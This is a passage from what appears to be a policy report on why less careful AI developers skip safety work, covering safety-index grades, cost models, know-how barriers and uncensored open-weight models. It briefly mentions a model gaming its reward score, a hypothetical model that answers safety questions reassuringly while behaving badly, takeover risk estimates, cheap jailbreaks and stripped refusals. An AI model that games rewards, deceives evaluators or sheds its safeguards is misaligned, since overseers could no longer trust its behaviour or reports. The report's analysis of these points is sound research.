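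This would require much more of members than lending their names. But SAFE was still a proposal on September 2, when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, 2026). The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's purpose as shared learning rather than blame or enforcement.

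The draft also gives companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose. For a developer worried about lawsuits, reporting could easily do more harm than good. An NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies had so far only had to discuss the idea. Their first embarrassing accident will be a better test of whether they are willing to report. Even then, a developer that reports nothing may have had no accidents, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

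### The strongest claim the evidence allows

Free and shared tools have reached at least one capable but careless developer. For a year, that developer has run them on frontier models and published the results, including some unflattering ones. It says the results also led it to add or improve an easily implemented safeguard. None of the cases here shows a shared tool causing a careless developer to delay or cancel a model.

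The best evidence that cost mattered is the timing of xAI's alignment audit. xAI's August 2025 report did not include one. Anthropic released its auditing tool, Petri, that October, and by April 2026 xAI had adapted it and published the results. This is what we would expect if the cost of building a tool had been the obstacle. But xAI had also faced public criticism for its missing safety report, and it might have built its own tool anyway. One company's example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

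A record of every major release would help much more than another membership list. For each model, it would show which tests the developer ran and when, any limits the developer had set in advance, and what the developer did about the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a start. It compares developers' published tests and sometimes notes the software they used, but it would need to add decisions and dates, and an independent party would have to check the companies' answers. For guard models, the useful figures are the share of conversations screened and the share blocked.

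With several years of records of which safety tests developers run, researchers could see whether developers that had never run a kind of test started after a free version appeared. Comparing this with the uptake of tests that stayed expensive over the same period would help separate the effect of price from that of new laws or bad publicity. If less careful developers took up both kinds of test equally fast, the free tools probably didn't cause the increase.

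## Well-funded developers that skip cheap testing and documentation

Some safety work costs so little that saving money isn't a plausible reason for a well-funded developer to skip it. One example is a model card, a short document published with a model that describes its abilities, tests and limits. Another is a safety framework, a written set of rules for handling dangerous abilities, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A third is a whistleblowing policy, which tells employees how to report a danger and protects them from punishment for doing so. If cost holds less careful developers back, we would expect them to at least have these documents and publish the results of a few standard tests.

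Suppose five people, each costing $1 million a year, spend three months writing a framework and a whistleblowing policy. The work would cost $1.25 million, or about 0.6 percent of what Z.ai, a fairly small developer, spent on research compute in a year. The cost per person is a generous guess, and the total would be negligible for a company as large as xAI.

### What the AI Safety Index found

The most detailed comparison of who does this work is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. It was still the latest edition on the institute's website in early December.

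The grading sheets list what each company had published about its main model. They cover tests for five kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming against the developer, and manipulation of people.

| Developer and model | Overall grade | Areas with published tests | Outside testing before release | Published framework | Published whistleblowing policy |
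|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | D- | 0 | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | D- | 0 | None reported | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | F | 4 | None reported | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | 0 | None reported | No | No |
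| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | F | 0 | None reported | No | No |

The count overstates xAI's testing, because xAI mostly ran short public tests. Its evidence on hacking came from two of these tests, while Meta also gave its model realistic attacks to carry out and hired an outside firm to check the model's abilities.

Z.ai gets a zero for hacking even though it published a score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic uses the same test to judge how dangerous its models are, but Z.ai presented its score as an achievement and didn't discuss risk. Z.ai had already paid for the test, so cost can't explain the omission.

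Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a fuller framework and a long report on Muse Spark, in which it concluded that without safeguards the model posed a high risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons. Outside testers had finished their work before Meta's own staff began using the model widely. The reviewers noticed a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership. Meta could easily have afforded all this a year earlier, so the change in leadership explains the improvement better than a change in cost.

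The reviewers criticised xAI for "gaping holes" in its testing and over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

### How far to trust the grades

The index depends on judgement, since reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator and not every reviewer graded every subject. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The scores at the bottom are close together, and xAI's 0.65 was 0.05 short of a D-. xAI's assessment in the sheets on testing is also based on Grok 4.1, although the company had published a longer report on Grok 4.20 in April.

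Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey either, which left the institute with only public information about four of the nine companies. Not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because one indicator is whether it answered the survey. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

These problems affect the ranking, but they matter much less for the question of cost, because a stricter or more lenient reviewer would still have found no published framework at DeepSeek or Mistral.

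However, good documents don't guarantee good protection. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, came third in the index and has a detailed framework. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, which Google could surely afford.

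### Documents that companies keep private

Several companies have written whistleblowing policies that they don't publish. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel for reports. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't read, and Google described its rules in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Putting an existing document on a website costs almost nothing, so money doesn't explain why these companies haven't done it. They may worry that publication would invite criticism or hold them to the text.

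A company that publishes a policy can still treat critics badly, and the reviewers thought OpenAI's record fell short of its policy. Meta has enforced an agreement that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from disparaging the company and sets a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

Safety reports show a similar gap between doing the work and publishing it. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. If it had, testing didn't cause the delay. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said it didn't need one because the model wasn't at the frontier. That is reasonable for a minor model, but it leaves the developer to decide which models count as minor.

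xAI's report on Grok 4 came more than a month after the model, as an earlier section described. DeepSeek's V4 is a more serious case. The company released it in the spring of 2026, and by June 3 the institute had found no published tests for any of the five dangers. DeepSeek gave the institute no explanation.

Cost does seem to explain some of the safety work that the most careful companies skip. A human uplift trial, which is a controlled comparison of how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, needs many participants, expert supervision and sometimes a laboratory. None of the nine companies ran one on the model that the index graded, though Anthropic had run them on the previous version of Claude Opus. None had commissioned an independent review of its safety tests either. The laggards also skip cheap work, and a lower price can do little about that.

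### How outside pressure changes a developer's choices

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a July 2026 Redwood Research essay by Buck Shlegeris, helps explain why a developer might ignore a cheap, effective measure. Redwood studies ways to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned.

Safety researchers often assume that a developer will give up a limited amount of usefulness, such as speed or performance, for safety. They also assume it will use this safety budget on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. If both assumptions are right, then when a measure takes away less usefulness, the developer can get more safety from the same budget.

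Shlegeris thinks the assumptions hold for a developer that takes the danger seriously but is in a hurry, perhaps because it fears what would happen if a rival a year behind caught up. They can also hold for a less concerned developer that bargains with people who are concerned. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company made changes up to a certain total cost. They would choose the changes that reduced risk most and, because they work there, could check that the company kept its word.

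The assumptions fail when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them. In the adoption rule from the start of this report, their approval is part of the private benefit. If $a$ is the value of that approval and $b_0$ is the rest of the private benefit, the developer adopts a measure when

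$$b_0 + a + we \geq c$$

Suppose an indifferent developer, for which $w$ is zero, is considering two measures. A glossy test report costs $1 million, prevents little harm and spares the company $3 million worth of criticism. A monitoring system also costs $1 million and prevents far more harm, but the company gains only $200,000 from it because nobody outside can see it. The developer publishes the report and skips the monitoring, and would still skip it if researchers cut its cost to $400,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a large fall in cost can have no effect.

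In principle, a regulator could cap the total risk that a company may impose, which would give the company a reason to find the cheapest measures that really work. Shlegeris doubts that this will happen. He expects developers to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent chance of an AI takeover each year, and he thinks a government that believed such a figure would do something far more drastic than set a cap. If a company does persuade a regulator that its risk is below some limit, he would be more suspicious of the company's estimate than of the limit.

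Shlegeris advises judging a measure partly by how easily outsiders can understand it, demand it and check it. He also favours measures that still work when a company applies them half-heartedly. The essay offers a model of behaviour but no data. Shlegeris still considers cost an important influence on what companies will accept, and he thinks a few employees installing cheap safeguards could remove a good deal of risk. But a company would have to employ such people and let them work, which is doubtful at less careful developers.

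### Disbelief, haste, legal risk and lack of staff

Disbelief in the danger fits Mistral best as an explanation. The index's reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. The explanation fits Z.ai poorly, because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Nobody in the leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed, yet all three companies have safety frameworks and Z.ai doesn't. Elon Musk also supported a Californian AI safety bill, SB 1047, while his own company did little. Leaders who believe in the danger therefore don't necessarily adopt safety measures, even inexpensive ones.

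Haste explains a late report better than it explains a missing framework. A team rushing to launch a model may put off writing its model card for a few weeks, but a company can write a framework at any time. Mistral promised one at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 and still hadn't published it two years later.

Legal risk is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to test because companies rarely admit to it. When a framework sets a definite limit, critics can check whether the company stays within it, as xAI found when one of its models exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. A court could make the same comparison, which may be one reason the published frameworks contain so few numerical limits. Legal risk can't be decisive for every company, though, because OpenAI faces several lawsuits over deaths and still publishes some of the most extensive test results in the industry.

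Lack of staff probably limits xAI, given how few safety employees Olson counted there, but the company could easily afford to hire more. In June 2026, a former engineer claimed that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). If the claim is true, xAI was losing people who cared about safety through its own decisions. A lack of staff explains even less at Z.ai and Alibaba, which have dedicated safety teams but have not published frameworks.

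None of the four explanations fits every company. What the laggards share is that, until recently, leaving these documents out had few consequences.

### What has moved developers

Legal deadlines have the clearest effect on what developers publish. European duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and send those who do monthly updates on the investigation. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as these deadlines approached.

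Some documents clearly show the law's influence. Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase taken almost unchanged from SB 53. Legal duties also broadened the paperwork at Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, which now has a separate framework for legal compliance alongside its voluntary policy. The legal framework covers hacking and harmful manipulation, which aren't among the voluntary policy's main thresholds. Europe's code of practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to consider both risks.

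xAI's timing also fits. It had promised a final framework by May 2025 and missed that date, with no penalty. It published the framework on August 20, the same date as the Grok 4 model card and less than three weeks after the European duties began. Journalists and rival researchers had criticised the company in July, so the law may not deserve all the credit.

Mistral is the obvious counterexample. It is based in the European Union and signed the whole code of practice, but it did much worse in the index than Meta, which refused to sign. One possible explanation is that Mistral has a framework outsiders can't see, since the code has companies send their frameworks to the regulator without necessarily publishing them in full. The EU also couldn't fine developers under these rules until August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence. The next edition of the index will be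 a better test of whether enforcement changes Mistral's behaviour.

Chinese developers must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and label AI-generated content, and serious violations can bring fines of up to 5 percent of turnover. But no binding national rule in China covers the assessment of extreme risks from frontier models. The reviewers thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation, and that the companies showed little safety leadership of their own. That suggests these companies might well test for extreme risks if Beijing required it.

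A specific scandal can also push a developer to adopt a safety measure. In February and May 2025, unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers, led it first to censor political content and then to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing the prompts, which made it more open on this one measure than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, three higher-ranked companies that don't publish theirs. As Shlegeris's account would predict, xAI chose a measure that took little effort and directly addressed the complaint.

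General bad publicity seems to have less effect. The index gets international coverage, including AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). But after receiving a D in the winter 2025 edition, xAI didn't answer the next survey.

Governments can influence model releases as well as documentation. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its abilities. The public release followed on July 9, about two weeks after the preview. OpenAI is not a laggard, but delaying its flagship model by two weeks probably cost it far more than it would cost DeepSeek or Mistral to produce any of the documents they leave out.

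Laws that require documents can still produce weak ones. The reviewers found that the new frameworks rarely set numerical limits and often don't make clear who has the authority to stop a release. xAI's framework has no procedure that connects a breached limit to a deployment decision. Several other developers have weakened their pledges to pause, as Anthropic did. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met their legal duties. These include duties concerning the developers' own frameworks, and a company that wrote vague limits will find them easy to meet.

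## Whether smaller developers have the know-how

Companies that skip easy paperwork are mostly unwilling to do it, but harder safety work also takes skill. A developer may want to use a free safety method and still fail to make it work. Economists and philosophers distinguish two causes of similar failures in other fields.

### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

Tacit knowledge is know-how that written instructions don't fully convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Similarly, an engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may see from a graph that one is going wrong before being able to say why.

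*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) introduced the term for an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and apply knowledge from outside. Absorptive capacity is a property of the recipient, unlike tacitness, which is a property of the knowledge. A company with no chemists could find a chemistry paper useless even if it spelled out every step, because the company lacks absorptive capacity. Tacit knowledge is the problem when an expert laboratory fails to repeat a published experiment because the original team never wrote down one of its habits. Inventors can make knowledge less tacit by publishing their code or working alongside the people who want to learn, but a lack of absorptive capacity remains until the recipient learns more.

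Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm has to do some research of its own to benefit from other people's. A simplified version of their model is

$$K = R + a(R)\,(S + T)$$

Here $K$ is the firm's useful knowledge, $R$ is what it learns from its own research, $S$ is what leaks from competitors, and $T$ is what comes from universities and other outsiders. The firm's absorptive capacity, $a$, is between 0 and 1 and rises with $R$. If a developer has done no safety research and its $a$ is close to zero, publishing twice as many safety methods will barely help it. The exception is knowledge that anyone can use without training, for which $a$ is close to 1 whatever the firm does. For example, Let's Encrypt made website certificates usable with almost no training.

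To test the argument, Cohen and Levinthal used research spending from 1,719 business units in American manufacturing and a survey of laboratory managers. They expected firms to do more research when outside knowledge was harder to use. Basic science is usually harder for a firm to use than applied science, because it isn't written with the firm's problems in mind. For each extra point of relevance that managers gave a basic science on a seven-point scale, firms spent about 0.19 percentage points more of their sales on research. For an applied science, they spent about 0.08 points less. Computer science is an applied field but looked more like a basic one, perhaps because it was moving so fast that firms needed more research to keep up. AI is moving faster still. This evidence is indirect, because it measures what firms spent rather than how well they learned.

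Hiring an expert only partly solves the problem. According to Cohen and Levinthal, new technical staff take a long time to become useful because they have to learn how the firm works, and much of that knowledge is tacit. Their colleagues also need enough background to understand them. A lone safety specialist at a company of software engineers could easily give good advice that nobody there knows how to carry out.

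A firm that neglects a field for long enough can reach a state called "lockout". It doesn't know enough to notice that the field has become important, so it doesn't invest, and catching up gets more expensive every year. This may describe some developers that have ignored safety research, and from the outside lockout would look very much like indifference.

### What a team needs to use a published method

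Training on human feedback is a good test of how much know-how a safety method requires, because OpenAI published the method early and many people wanted to copy it. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *Safety Tax*, reproduced OpenAI's 2020 version, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They chose it over the later InstructGPT because summaries are short and easy to judge. They were experienced, working at Hugging Face, the Canadian institute Mila and the Chinese company NetEase, but theirs was the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results improved with model size, and it came more than three years after the original.

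The team needed summaries written by people, and pairs of summaries labeled with the one people preferred. OpenAI had released both, which removed a large expense, but the data came with little explanation. The smallest model trained to predict the preferences was right 77 percent of the time on one batch of comparisons and 51 percent on another, about the same as guessing. A newcomer who tested only on the second batch might have concluded that the code was broken.

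Huang and colleagues list 25 details they had to specify to build a working training pipeline, some of which they could find only in OpenAI's code or had to guess. One formula in the original paper had a typo, which the code contradicted. Another detail is the choice of two special markers, one that ends a summary and one that fills the empty space after it. Programmers commonly use the same marker for both, but training then ignores the end marker along with the filler, so the model never learns to stop writing.

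**Tests that detect failure.** As with InstructGPT, the last stage of training uses a second model, the reward model, to score the output. The training tries to maximise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from the version trained on people's summaries, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. In two runs with the smallest model, this total went up, as it was supposed to. But the model had learned to run its words together without spaces, and a separate AI judge preferred its summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time. Anyone who watched only the training score would have thought these were among the best runs.

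Developers also need the judgement to interpret results. The judge's low marks showed that something was wrong, but the team had to read the summaries to find out what. That was easy, because anyone can see that the words have no spaces between them. It would be much harder to notice that a model had learned to give reassuring answers to questions about safety while behaving just as badly in long tasks.

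The training ran on machines with eight H100 chips each, so money was not the main obstacle. Once the team had published its code, the next group could skip most of the work. The team's two larger models outperformed the one OpenAI had released, and its best model beat the human summaries nearly 80 percent of the time according to the AI judge.

Later projects have published more of the process. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released Tülu 3, a complete recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, with the training data, code and tests. The data included examples of harmful requests and how to refuse them. A year later the institute released Olmo 3, which made the pretraining process public as well. Developers can now learn by changing one part of a working recipe at a time, which is far easier than reconstructing the recipe from a paper.

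Researchers can also simplify a method so that it takes less skill to use. Direct preference optimization (DPO) became popular because it trains a model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or the unstable last stage. But Huang and colleagues found that DPO was less accurate than an ordinary reward model at predicting which summary people would prefer, at all three model sizes they tried. DPO may still be the better choice for a small team, because a slight loss of accuracy is safer than an unnoticed failure in the more complex method.

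This suggests that know-how is a smaller barrier than it first appears for the laggards that matter most. A company that can build a model close to the frontier already has a training pipeline and people who can run it, and training a model to refuse requests uses the same skills as training it to write code. But such a company may lack experience with dangers that its customers never complain about.

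### Dangerous-capability tests reward a lack of skill

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a free template for developers whose models are well behind the best, shows where that experience matters. It begins with cheap public tests, and the developer can treat a model as not posing a catastrophic risk as long as it scores below certain thresholds. If the model reaches any threshold, or has had special training on biological data, the developer has to run more thorough tests and may have to stop development until it has adequate protections.

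The template leaves the thresholds blank. One of the tests consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, on which human experts score 79 percent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73 percent and the older GPT-4o 57 percent. A threshold of 50 percent would trigger the stricter rules for a model like GPT-4o, while a threshold of 75 percent would exempt even o1-preview. METR advises a conservative threshold, but the developer has to choose the number. It also has to name an outside auditor and decide who is responsible for running the tests.

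The template uses early 2024 as its example of the frontier, so a capable small developer in late 2026 would probably go straight to the stricter part. It would then have to show that its model can't do a dangerous task even after a serious attempt to make it succeed, using further training, good tools and several copies of the model working together. This takes skill, and a team that does it badly will get a low score, which allows the company to carry on.

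Incompetence is more dangerous in safety testing than in most engineering because it is harder to notice. A team that tries and fails to make its model better at programming will see a disappointing score and know to try again. But if a team fails to bring out a model's ability to help with a weapon, the model will look safe and the team will have no reason to investigate further. Free testing software makes the test easier to run but doesn't remove this problem.

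### Help in person

Tacit knowledge passes most easily between people who work together, so direct help could convey what documents can't. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Published company policies* includes an offer to support developers that are exploring one, but doesn't name any company that has accepted. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the European code of practice, is in the public domain, so a developer can copy its wording.

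Companies outside the leading few do seem able to write a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published policies by March 2025, including Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere, though it doesn't say that METR helped any of them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among companies that had promised a framework but not published one. A lack of know-how is unlikely to explain this, since less prominent companies had published theirs.

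A secondment would probably teach a small developer more about testing and training than a template would. An experienced tester who spent six months there would learn the developer's systems and could show its staff how to recognise a badly run test. Cohen and Levinthal describe Japanese firms that moved researchers through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years, because shallow experience was not enough. But a developer is unlikely to lend its staff to a rival or let a rival's employee see its models, so a government institute or a nonprofit would be a more acceptable source of help. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, give small developers more people to hire, but those people may not want to work for them.

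Some know-how is also risky to pass on. Developers can share most organisational practices with little danger, including how they assess risks, organise attacks on their own models, use outside auditors, check the backgrounds of staff and prevent any single employee from releasing a model. Three kinds of technical knowledge need more care. Tests of dangerous abilities can alert a rival to an ability worth developing, alignment methods can make models more capable as well as safer, and details of a company's computer security can help someone break in. Accident reports are somewhere in between, because they can help other developers learn but may create legal liability or reveal what a model can do.

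Cybersecurity companies deal with this by publishing general advice and sharing the details privately or in closed groups. If AI developers do the same, the laggards will get the general advice, but the detailed knowledge about testing and alignment that they are most likely to lack will circulate among companies that already trust one another.

### AI agents as a substitute for experts

By late 2026 a small developer can also let AI agents do the skilled work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much agents do for its own researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without help 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers getting better at choosing what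 to delegate may explain some of the improvement.

Agents are probably best at supplying the kind of know-how that Huang and colleagues had to piece together. An agent can read a paper and its code, notice where they disagree and try both versions overnight. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's teams use agents to solve infrastructure problems that once needed specialist support. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is a lot for a small company, but a team with a few safety projects would need far less, and buying agents may be easier than hiring an expert who would rather work elsewhere.

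AI agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI has experts who can tell which results to keep. A developer without such experts would have much weaker grounds for accepting or rejecting the agents' work.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent fails on a fraction $f$ of tasks, and the person checking its work catches a fraction $d$ of the failures and never rejects good work. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

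$$\frac{f(1-d)}{1-fd}$$

| Task | Agent's success rate | Wrong if the checker catches 90% of failures | Wrong if the checker catches 50% | Wrong with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% | 3% | 12% | 21% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 11% | 37% | 54% |
| Complex code for running models | 25% | 23% | 60% | 75% |

The catch rates are illustrative. Even a beginner should catch a good share of real failures, because in many of them the program crashes or the agent reports that it is stuck. The failures that matter for safety look like success, as when the training score rose while the summaries turned to gibberish.

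Even experts miss some of these. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, and The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mathematicians have programs that can check a formal proof line by line, but nobody has a program like that for deciding whether a model is safe.

Agents also do the job they are given, so someone has to know what to ask for. The agents that Srinivasan and colleagues asked to build a sepsis program paid too little attention to patients' safety until someone told the coordinator to appoint a safety lead. OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised their agents' judgement about research, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge the results. But one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last, and if agents acquire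 good judgement too, much of this objection will disappear.

Until then, a developer without experts could check its agents' work by planting faults. Outside researchers could supply a model they had trained to misbehave, and the developer could see whether its agents' tests caught it. If the tests missed the fault, the developer would know not to trust them, even without understanding why they failed. But a test that catches the planted fault may still miss others, and somebody with experience has to decide which faults to plant.

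## Whether users of open-weight models keep or remove safety measures

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can keep every safety measure switched on, whatever its customers prefer. Once it publishes the weights, everyone who downloads the model decides which of the developer's measures to keep. The developer can't see those decisions or recall the copies if it later discovers a fault. Several developers with poor safety grades publish their weights, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Getting them to adopt a measure achieves little if the users who matter most then remove it.

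How easily a user can drop a safety measure depends on where the developer put it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so every copy includes the refusals unless a user acts to remove them. A guard model is separate software, so a user can avoid it by not installing it. A licence only sets conditions on use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies have been replacing licences that allow any use, but someone who runs a model on a private computer can break those policies without anyone noticing. A company with lawyers and customers has more reason to obey them.

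Users tend to keep safety measures that are built into a model's weights because doing so takes no effort, much as customers kept encryption once their hosting companies turned it on. However, people can remove a model's trained refusals quickly and cheaply, then share the modified model so that others don't have to repeat the work.

### How many modified models people share

Most of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. Three surveys have tried to count the models there that lack safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a classifier based on each model's description and the models and datasets it came from. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for words such as "uncensored" in model names, tags and descriptions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) used a keyword search and a language model to sort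 the results.

| Survey | Data up to | Models or repositories found | Share of a wider total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | 11,598 | 1.7% of about 700,000 language models |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | 0.4% of about 2 million models of all kinds |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Not given |

None of the three gives a share of derived models (models made by altering another model) alone. That share would be somewhat higher than those in the table, because both totals also include original models.

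The counts also measure different things. Only 3,471 of 10a Labs' repositories are models that someone had newly stripped of safety training. Another 8,164 are compressed copies of such models, which run more easily on home computers, and the rest are harmful datasets or mixtures of models. No human checked the survey's classifier. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes unmodified original models such as GPT-J and Mistral-7B. Seven of these originals account for about 40 percent of its reported downloads, so its average of 15,461 downloads per model is a poor measure of demand for modified ones.

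Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is a better guide, although it lacks data for about a tenth of the repositories. One popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had almost as many, at 38.4 million. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open models, and in September 2025 the Qwen and Llama families alone had 649 million downloads. Modified models therefore had about one download for every fifteen from those two families, and the ratio would be lower if the other families were included.

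As with guard models, download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. So Sokhansanj also looked at OpenRouter, a large service that provides cloud access to models, and found only one uncensored model among its 529. People who use open models through a cloud service therefore mostly get the version with refusals, though 10a Labs describes another company that sells access to models without refusals.

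Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 models modified to remove safety measures and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified models. Larger models were no harder to modify than small ones.

The supply of stripped models is also growing. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 a month until November 2025, when stripping models became much easier, and about 338 a month afterwards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 stripped models of one common type, up from about 600 in 2024. But downloads of mainstream models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, reaching 2.04 billion by Lambert and Brand's count, so modified models' share may not have risen much, if at all.

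Taking down individual models does little, because other people have usually copied them. Three accounts made just over half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so Hugging Face could intervene more effectively by targeting those accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models are still circulating.

### Losing safety by accident

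Many users weaken a model's safety without meaning to. A hospital or software company that wants a specialised assistant often fine-tunes an open model on its own data, which can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a test of medical questions barely changed, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent, and it began to explain how to make illegal substances. The test a hospital would care about most did not reveal this loss of safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples, which a filter for toxic text won't catch, can severely damage a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the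 same effect from training on school mathematics.

This damage to safety isn't inevitable. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. One family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer, three others were less safe, and the result for a fifth depended on model size.

How often this happens across all fine-tuned models is unclear. The published experiments mostly use models that the researchers trained themselves or picked for a reason. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) audited models from Hugging Face, but by its own account the selection favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some unsafe ones, so it can't supply a general rate either. The measurements can also be unreliable, because fine-tuned models sometimes answer with nonsense, which automatic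 judges then label safe or unsafe more or less arbitrarily (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Testing a random sample of fine-tuned models, each against its parent, would settle the matter.

Making safety measures easier to keep could most plausibly help users who lose them by accident, because these users don't object to the refusals. *SafeTune* describes a repair that blends the fine-tuned weights with the originals, which restored much of the lost safety in under five seconds of computing and barely changed the medical score. The repair still took some skill. In one run, a simpler method applied at full strength left the model refusing only 13.5 percent of harmful requests and failing most of the medical questions. A company that never tests for harmful answers also won't know that its model needs repair. Fine-tuning services could run both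 the test and the repair by default.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. If it never learned that material, a user who wants it has to train the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and at UK AISI.

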